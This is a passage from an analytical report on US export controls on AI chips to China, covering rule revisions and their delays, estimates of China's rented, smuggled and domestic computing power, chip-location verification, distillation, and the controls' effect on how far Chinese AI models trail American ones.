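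| Date | Measure limited | Response | Revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing and link speed, if both are high | A800 and H800, with slower links, from November 2022 | TPP and performance density, November 2023 | 12 months |
| October 2022 | Chips shipped to China | Renting abroad, a concern BIS acknowledged in October 2023 | Aggregate TPP supplied to Chinese companies, November 2026 | 37 months |
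| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | H20, with fast memory, from early 2024 | Licence for the H20, April 2025, eased in July | About 14 months |
| October 2023 | Factories' orders from Chinese companies | Order through another designer, discovered October 2024 | Presumption that advanced chips are restricted, January 2025 | 3 months |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | Stockpiling | None specific to it | – |
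| January 2025 | Total TPP per country | Objections from companies and governments | Abandoned May 2025, rescinded November 2026 | – |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, for case-by-case review | Chinese limits on imports | None | – |

The delays for renting and for factory orders are counted from when officials or analysts noticed the problem, so they understate how long the gaps were open. The delays still differ greatly. BIS could tighten the factory rule quickly because it already regulated the factories and only had to change what they presumed. Stopping the H20 also required no new technical work, only a letter, but officials took fourteen months to decide to send it. Renting raised a harder legal question and affected friendly countries, and the worldwide rule that would have limited it indirectly was dropped after a new president took office.

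A public commenter warned BIS about companies renting chips soon after the first rule came out. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" and asked cloud companies for suggestions. For most of the following three years, BIS knew about the gap but lacked either the authority or the political backing to close it, so better technical monitoring would not have shortened the delay.

How much a late revision can still achieve depends on the kind of gap it closes. Chinese companies kept the H800s they had bought before the rule changed, whereas a late rule on renting can still end a customer's access. The twelve months before the 2023 revision may therefore have harmed the US more per chip than the three years of renting.

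### Adaptation and changes of policy

Up to 2024, BIS had to close gaps that companies opened by adapting to its rules. Since then, the largest changes in what a Chinese company could legally obtain have mostly come from US policy decisions, which required no new engineering in China or new product from Nvidia. The US abandoned the national caps, allowed H20 sales to China again and agreed to consider H200 exports. It also suspended the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in the trade truce of autumn 2025, and made its rule on Chinese companies abroad unclear for about a year.

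The two causes are hard to separate completely. Officials defended the H200 decision partly by pointing to Huawei's progress, so Chinese substitution, or the prospect of it, contributed to the change of policy. The H20 reversal followed Chinese pressure on rare earths, a response to American trade policy in general, including the chip rules. A target can weaken a control by making it more harmful to the country that imposed it, even without finding a way around it.

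The first drafting error was as large as any later concession in terms of processing power alone. The H800, which Nvidia sold freely for about seven months in 2023, has the same TPP as the H200. The US let the H800 through because it had chosen the wrong measure, but it offered the H200 on purpose, with a limit on quantity and a charge on each chip. Someone who thinks the controls were badly designed can cite the H800 and the H20. The H200 is evidence about whether a government will keep to a strict control once it becomes burdensome, and a better measure would not have prevented the decision to offer it.

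## Estimates of the computing power China obtains

The importance of a gap in the chip rules depends on how much computing power passes through it, and nobody publishes that figure. Smugglers hide their shipments, cloud companies keep their customer lists private, and Chinese chipmakers disclose only part of their output. Analysts therefore have to estimate, and their totals for 2026 range from 2.8 million to roughly 6 million H100-equivalents.

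### Counting chips and counting work

Analysts can estimate China's computing power from the supply side, by adding up the chips that Chinese users access by every route, or from the demand side, by working out how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. In April 2026, two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk each used a different one of these methods and compared results only after both had finished. Both estimates were about 2.8 million chips.

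The supply-side article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, gives these figures in H100-equivalents:

| Channel | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

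Legal purchases have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies whose filings indicate how much they sell in China. The figures for renting and for most of the smuggling come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws a plausible value for each unknown, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the channels' lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, which is too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

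On the demand side, ChinaTalk estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips in service run at perhaps 55% of capacity, so these uses require 431,000 of them. For training, the article started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, added half for suspected underreporting, and scaled up to include the country's other developers, reaching 298 million chip-hours a year. That requires about 128,000 chips if each is available for training four months a year and runs at 80% of capacity. Training and the other uses together require about 558,000 chips.

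The last step was to assume that only 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment, which multiplies the total by five. The 20% comes from conversations and from the range other analysts commonly give, and the article's plausible range is 10% to 30%. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%. Some idle time may also be counted twice, because the training figure already allows for the months between runs. The agreement between the two methods therefore only weakly supports either one.

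The H100-equivalent is another source of error because it measures peak 8-bit arithmetic but not memory speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s and counts them as 224,000 H100s. They would count as about 1.8 million H100s if measured by memory speed.

Official figures are also hard to interpret, because their H100 equivalent depends on the precision of the operations counted. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's estimates for the three channels inside China add up to 1.8 million.

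### Why the rented share fell

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. IFP attributed nearly a quarter of the current supply to renting and about a fifth to smuggling, Hindustan Times reports. In November ChinaTalk revised its own model and estimated that rented chips supplied about a fifth of the total, down from more than a third in its April estimate.

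| Estimate | Total | Rented abroad | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million | 36% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million | Nearly a quarter |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |

The estimates of rented computing power are nearly the same, but its share fell because the estimates of other computing power rose. Part of that rise is real, since Chinese companies kept acquiring chips through 2026. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that this year they bought, for AI, more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type that falls just under the export limits. A card just below 4,800 TPP counts as 0.3 of an H100, so a million of them add at most about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the estimates also use different models, so the apparent doubling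 between April and November is a poor measure of growth.

ChinaTalk's November article also calculated shares for the chips that can train the most advanced models, which it assumed were those in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips made up a third of these, or about 1.2 million of an implied total of 3.6 million. A chip in a small or badly connected cluster still counts towards the national total and can run models for users, but it contributes little to a leading company's largest training run.

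### Renting

Estimates of how much computing power China rents are more uncertain than the similar figures in the table suggest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the premise that American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, then considers how much of this could be going to Chinese customers after American AI companies' own use. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

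Data centres are easier to observe than customer lists. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in the Malaysian state of Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the rented total was 1.2 million by November, most of it was less than a year old, and the April estimate of 1.03 million was probably too high for its date. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. American officials who want to enforce the November rule could therefore start with a few sites, although the data may omit small providers.

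In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and distant data centres. A reader objected that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably the greater obstacle. Later evidence supports the objection. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk's November article cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled.

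Demand for foreign capacity was still growing when BIS acted. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much computing power as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

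ChinaTalk's model of the new rule estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of computing power in large clusters. By the end of 2028, the delay is a little over a month for every 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops. Leaks and exemptions could shorten the delay considerably. For example, a company that appears to be ByteDance provides 69% of the revenue of the firm running the two largest Johor sites, and some of that customer's use might fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

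### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. IFP's estimate of a one-fifth share implies about 900,000 by October 2026, which is consistent with Epoch's figure after adding most of another year of smuggling.

Epoch averaged two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

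The first method depends mainly on the detection rate. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million. Epoch considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible and takes 25% as its central value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, men connected with the server maker Super Micro are being prosecuted over an alleged scheme that sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, but the missing chips may not all have gone to China.

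CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used this figure as a starting point, and Epoch adapted the method behind it for its dealer estimate, so the rough agreement among the three estimates does not independently confirm them. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro indictment became public.

Customs data provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the prices Epoch uses for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but rarely by a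 factor of six.

Records of individual sales show much smaller amounts. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, traced purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the universities bought 56 chips in about half a year, and the shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia totaled $13.4 million over several years. Such records include only chips that someone named openly, so they prove that the routes exist but don't show how many chips pass through them.

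Even the newest hardware gets past export controls. El Financiero's *Nvidia, en ‘aprietos’* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a bank loan and gave the rack's serial number in documents filed with Chinese regulators. Such a rack can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said the racks were too big to smuggle.

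Enforcement has had some effect. Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips after the US threatened to restrict shipments there. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

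### Checking where chips are and who uses them

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check compliance that could be ready within about a year. It rates three as highly effective, and all three check a chip's location.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. They also need to check that the machines work, because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers. Such visits are expensive. A cheaper method is to pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips and cannot get them back, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips.

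The third method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. The method cannot locate chips in a warehouse or in transit, and a sophisticated smuggler might be able to manipulate the timing. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to Hindustan Times, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed its own tracking technology.

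Knowing that a chip is in Johor does not reveal whether a Chinese company is renting it. To find out, suppliers would have to investigate who owns their customers, or auditors would have to examine how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective. They also expect private companies to do most of the checking, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

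### Licensed sales

The number of H200s that US rules allow China to buy is much easier to estimate than the number it has received. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates a ceiling of about 890,000 chips, because the January 2026 policy limits exports to half of American sales, and American customers bought a little under two million eligible chips the previous year. IFP put the ceiling at up to one million. Neither figure is a count of licences granted or chips delivered.

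The full 890,000 would add the same number of H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a third of ChinaTalk's April total. ChinaTalk left them out because the orders were unconfirmed. China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, but a large stock is waiting in Hong Kong, according to Hindustan Times. American officials have already approved these chips for sale, and Beijing could let them in if the November rule causes a shortage.

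### Chinese chips and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's will be on average between six and seven times as powerful.

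Other estimates of Huawei's share are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated 4% for 2026, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. IFP, quoted by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much as the United States. IFP measured output in Nvidia's newer B300s and compared Huawei with all American output, but it also estimated lower production by Huawei. On paper, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so IFP's range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents is about 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents.

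The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei can no longer buy legally from its South Korean suppliers. Epoch's estimate of production in 2026 shows how Huawei has worked around this:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
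| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of the chips are a redesign that doesn't use high-bandwidth memory. Huawei intends them for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's question, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. Another third use foreign memory. Many of these are the more powerful 910C, so they supply roughly 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Counts of "Chinese-made" chips therefore include many that depend on foreign memory obtained through evasion or stockpiling. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

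Chinese memory makers have not yet filled the gap. CXMT, the largest, has started making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Raising that share to three-fifths would triple CXMT's supply without another factory, so progress could be sudden. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, but even so calculates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

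Processors are a less immediate problem for China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer of Huawei's processors, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of processors a month. But SMIC fits only about half as many transistors in the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Epoch expects that gap to last until at least 2030 because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

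### Ninety per cent and four per cent

The bank UBS forecasts that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. This forecast covers only the Chinese market, so it is compatible with Epoch's 4% figure for Huawei, which compares Huawei's computing power with everything Nvidia sells worldwide.

A market share can also rise because competitors leave. Suppose Chinese companies sell 40 chips in China and foreign companies sell 60. If foreign sales fall to 5, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 89%, although Chinese sales have not changed. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are outside the Chinese market, so they would not lower this share.

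Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents add little to the world's supply but equal about a fifth of the 4.6 million that IFP thinks China can use. Domestic chips are now a substantial part of China's supply but are far from replacing American ones.

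China's computing power for advanced training has grown mainly because it has found other ways to use American chips, especially renting them. IFP expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's computing power that year. If the November rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have 6.0 million H100-equivalents instead of 8.8 million. That is more than it has now, and nearly half would still come from American-designed chips, bought legally or smuggled.

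Rhodium Group modelled a stricter case, in which the US stops unregulated renting and smuggling and also withdraws H200 licences. In 2027 American computing power would then be 12 times China's instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would rise to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fall to 5 if it grows as fast as Rhodium thinks possible. The result depends mostly on enforcement in the first year or two, and increasingly after that on whether companies such as CXMT and SMIC can produce usable memory and processors in large numbers.

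## Effects on Chinese AI models

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models of 2026 are about half a year behind the best American ones. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the chip controls, because American companies started earlier, have far more money and would probably have led anyway. Every estimate of the controls' effect therefore compares real Chinese models with a calculation of how good they would have been if China had been free to buy chips.

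### How far behind

Researchers usually measure the American lead by finding the earliest American model that scored as well as a new Chinese model and counting the months between the two releases. Using this method, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions stay secret, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. Release dates can also understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest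 models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason.

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released Qwen3.8. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the American lead at only a few weeks. But the American and British governments jointly assessed K3 and judged it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

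### From sixteen-fold to thirteen months

IFP, the think tank that estimated China's computing power, has also made the best-known attempt to explain the lead. According to ChinaTalk's account of the argument, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how ability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about 6.5 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, drawing on DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on the outputs of its R1 model.

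This calculation equates a 16-fold gap in compute, or four doublings, with 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace a follower would need two years to make up the gap through compute alone. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is twelvefold and the follower needs just over 13 months. IFP may not have reached its figure this way, but the comparison shows how much the figure depends on Chinese developers sharing in better methods. The 3.25-month rate explains why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to having four times as many chips, since 6.5 months is two doublings.

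Other analysts start from different numbers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* compares whole countries and uses a fivefold American advantage. IFP's comparison of leading developers is more relevant to the best models, but it requires knowing how each country divides its chips among companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

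| Assumption changed | Expected lead | Observed lead | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| American advantage is fivefold | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | 1 month |
| Tenfold compute is worth one to two years | 14–29 months | 6.5 months | 8–22 months |
| Lead measured on private tests | 13 months | 8–10 months | 3–5 months |

The amount left to explain ranges from one month to nearly two years, so the claim that distillation halves the lead is much less certain than it sounds. The remainder may also have other causes. Chinese developers read American research, avoid methods that others have found don't work, and wait a few months to buy training data and practice tasks at a fraction of the original price. Some may benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and suspects it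 accounts for somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation alone.

### The controls' own share

In its calculation, IFP attributes the American lead to compute, but export controls are only one reason China has less of it. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese companies could not have matched American spending on chips even without export controls.

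AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At normal prices, the Chinese companies could have bought 1.6 times as much computing power with the same budgets. That is about two-thirds of a doubling, which takes a little over two months at IFP's rate.

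On these rough figures, the controls directly account for perhaps a third of a 6.5-month lead. The true share could well be larger, because companies that can buy better chips at normal prices may also choose to spend more on them. ByteDance and Alibaba's application for more than a million H200s suggests that they would have done so. But American spending also accounts for part of the lead.

### Distillation

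Training on a stronger model's outputs has become more valuable because the leading developers' models now learn so much by trial and error. American companies use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A trailing developer can train on the resulting answers without repeating the failed attempts.

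In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A weak model can therefore learn a lot from a strong one, but the experiment didn't measure how much a model already near the frontier would gain from a competitor's, which is the quantity IFP needs.

Most of the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models comes from the American companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models (Toner 2026, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee). In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones, and they sometimes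 identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though a model could learn to do this from chatbot text on the open internet.

China rejects the accusations. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that its embassy called those against Moonshot entirely unfounded, and several leading Chinese developers deny depending on distillation. In late July, Beijing denounced American "hegemony" in AI and accused American companies of copying Chinese models, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so its figures deserve some caution. Message counts are also weak evidence of what the recipient learned from the messages. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting access to models.

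Part of the distillation may be a response to the chip controls. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven, for *The Imitation Trap*, that some Chinese developers were short of chips and good data and distilled Claude because it was quicker than building their own infrastructure. If so, the controls deprived them of computing power, and distillation hid some of the effect on their models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that distillation can help a developer keep closing the gap but will rarely let it pull ahead.

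### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. They cited the low training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, as proof that AI no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost as $5.576 million by multiplying 2,788,000 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Allen pointed out in testimony to a House committee that this covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. The figure also excludes salaries, the later training that turned V3 into R1, and hardware purchases. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the run, which would have cost $61 million to buy at an illustrative $30,000 each.

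The chips were H800s, which have the H100's full processing power but slower links between chips, and which Nvidia could sell to China until BIS corrected its first rule. V3 is therefore good evidence that a team can engineer around much of the disadvantage of slower links, but not of what a Chinese developer can do without advanced chips. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data exchange, and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Applied to those 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, the standard formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

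Allen sees some merit in the claim that such efficiency shows the controls are failing to restrain China, but rejects the conclusion that large numbers of chips are unnecessary. A developer that uses chips efficiently gets more from each additional one, so it has more reason to want them.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that efficiency narrows the gap between two developers only if the one with less compute benefits more. DeepSeek published its main methods, so American companies could adopt them, but its workarounds for slow links between chips were less useful to companies with fast links. Chan testified to another House committee that Chinese developers put much more of their research into efficiency, largely out of necessity, though American companies are pursuing some of the same techniques.

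A single strong model also reveals little about the rest of a country's AI industry. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim argues that controls can hold back a whole ecosystem more easily than they can stop an individual training run. A company with few chips can devote most of them to one run, as Olson would expect, and then be short of chips for experiments and customers. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing K3, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the updated model, according to Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that a shortage of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Benchmark scores don't measure these effects. But American companies run short too. Amazon doesn't expect to meet its cloud customers' demand this year or next, so a shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls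 are working.

### Delay now, a stronger rival later

Anthropic argues that the controls work. It says Chinese developers have world-class talent but are limited by a lack of computing power, and that they have stayed close to American developers only by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. On this view, a small American lead is a reason to close the loopholes.

Critics of the controls argue that pressure creates a competitor. The state-run Global Times' *Will US export controls ‘slow down’ China’s AI development?* claims that controls "only force out stronger internal momentum". It cites DeepSeek and K3, and argues that chips are only one ingredient of progress. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and its factories generate data that export rules cannot withhold. Nvidia's Huang made a similar argument about chips, saying that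 China should stay reliant on American technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so both have a commercial interest in this debate.

Studies of individual companies offer some evidence on whether controls create competitors. One study of thirty Chinese semiconductor firms found that they spent more on research and obtained more patents after the controls. This is consistent with controls creating competitors, but there are other possible explanations. China has subsidised chipmaking since long before 2022, and it added a third national chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes further support throughout the AI industry, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and subsidised computing power. The US government also tends to target the companies it considers most promising, and these might have expanded their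 research anyway. A sample of established firms can also miss those that shrank or never got started.

Whether subsidies undermine the finding depends on why the government paid them. Money that Beijing had already planned to spend is a rival explanation, but money it added because of the controls is part of the controls' effect on Chinese industry. Comparing similarly subsidised firms that lost different amounts of foreign supply would help to separate the two, though it would still measure effort more than results. Goldman Sachs estimates that only about 23% of SMIC's most advanced chips are usable, compared with more than 90% at TSMC, according to Heffernan.

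There is firmer evidence of the cost to American suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that when the US restricted exports to certain Chinese companies, their American suppliers lost about $130 billion in total market value, and the suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under restrictions, so the controls affected trade they did not cover. The market loss reflects investors' expectations, which may prove too pessimistic. Suppliers to large, fast-growing Chinese companies may also differ from other firms in ways that comparisons can't fully adjust for. The study is better evidence that controls are expensive for American suppliers than that they benefit China, since a lost sale may go to a Chinese competitor,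 a Japanese one or nobody.

The two positions differ mostly on what China would have done without the controls. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of a congressional commission on China, said that Beijing had already decided it could not depend on foreign technology. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 supports his view. In the same report, Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, thought tighter controls could speed up the move away from foreign technology by making Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but expected it to "take a while". Both may be right, since controls can delay Chinese models in 2027 and still bring forward the year in which China no longer needs Nvidia.

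### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule offers a chance to observe what happens when Chinese developers suddenly lose computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Bankers are reconsidering a loan to a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use.

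The spare capacity is the most direct sign that the rule is having an effect, because it suggests that customers have left or stayed away. Postponed models are harder to interpret, because existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain licences and executives may find it convenient to blame Washington for delays that have other causes. The effects are likely to differ between companies, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have chip stockpiles and other income, while smaller developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot lose money and need new models to attract investors.

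ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will add six months to the American lead in computing power. The effect on models should be smaller. IFP expected China's computing power to nearly double in 2027, so six months of growth is about half a doubling. At 3.25 months of model progress per doubling, that loss would set Chinese models back by about a month and a half. A developer that lost three-quarters of its own chips would lose two doublings, or 6.5 months.

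A change of a month and a half would be almost impossible to detect in the American lead, which has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. American developers also began blocking distillation shortly before the rule came out. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways round them. If IFP is right about distillation and the measures hold, the lead should grow towards 13 months, a far larger change than the rule would cause. A larger lead in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had worked. If the lead stayed the same while distillation remained blocked, that would cast doubt on IFP's explanation of it.

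Comparing companies should be more informative. ByteDance rents a lot of compute abroad but has banned the distillation of outside models, so the rule should hurt it more than the crackdown does. DeepSeek should be more exposed to the crackdown. It is among the companies accused of distillation, and people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times say it has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. The comparison is imperfect because ByteDance has stockpiles and may benefit from the exemption for recommender systems.

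The evidence would support the rule if the developers most dependent on rented chips fell furthest behind on private tests, and recovered if they obtained licences or H200s. It would count against the rule if they kept pace with the others through 2027, especially if the American government refused most licences and little capacity leaked through intermediaries. V5 will test a different part of the argument, whether domestic hardware can support a leading training run. It can if DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei chips and the model is no further behind than earlier Chinese models were. China might still not have enough of that hardware. Huawei has put many of its newest chips into a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China but has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

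## Tests of capability thresholds

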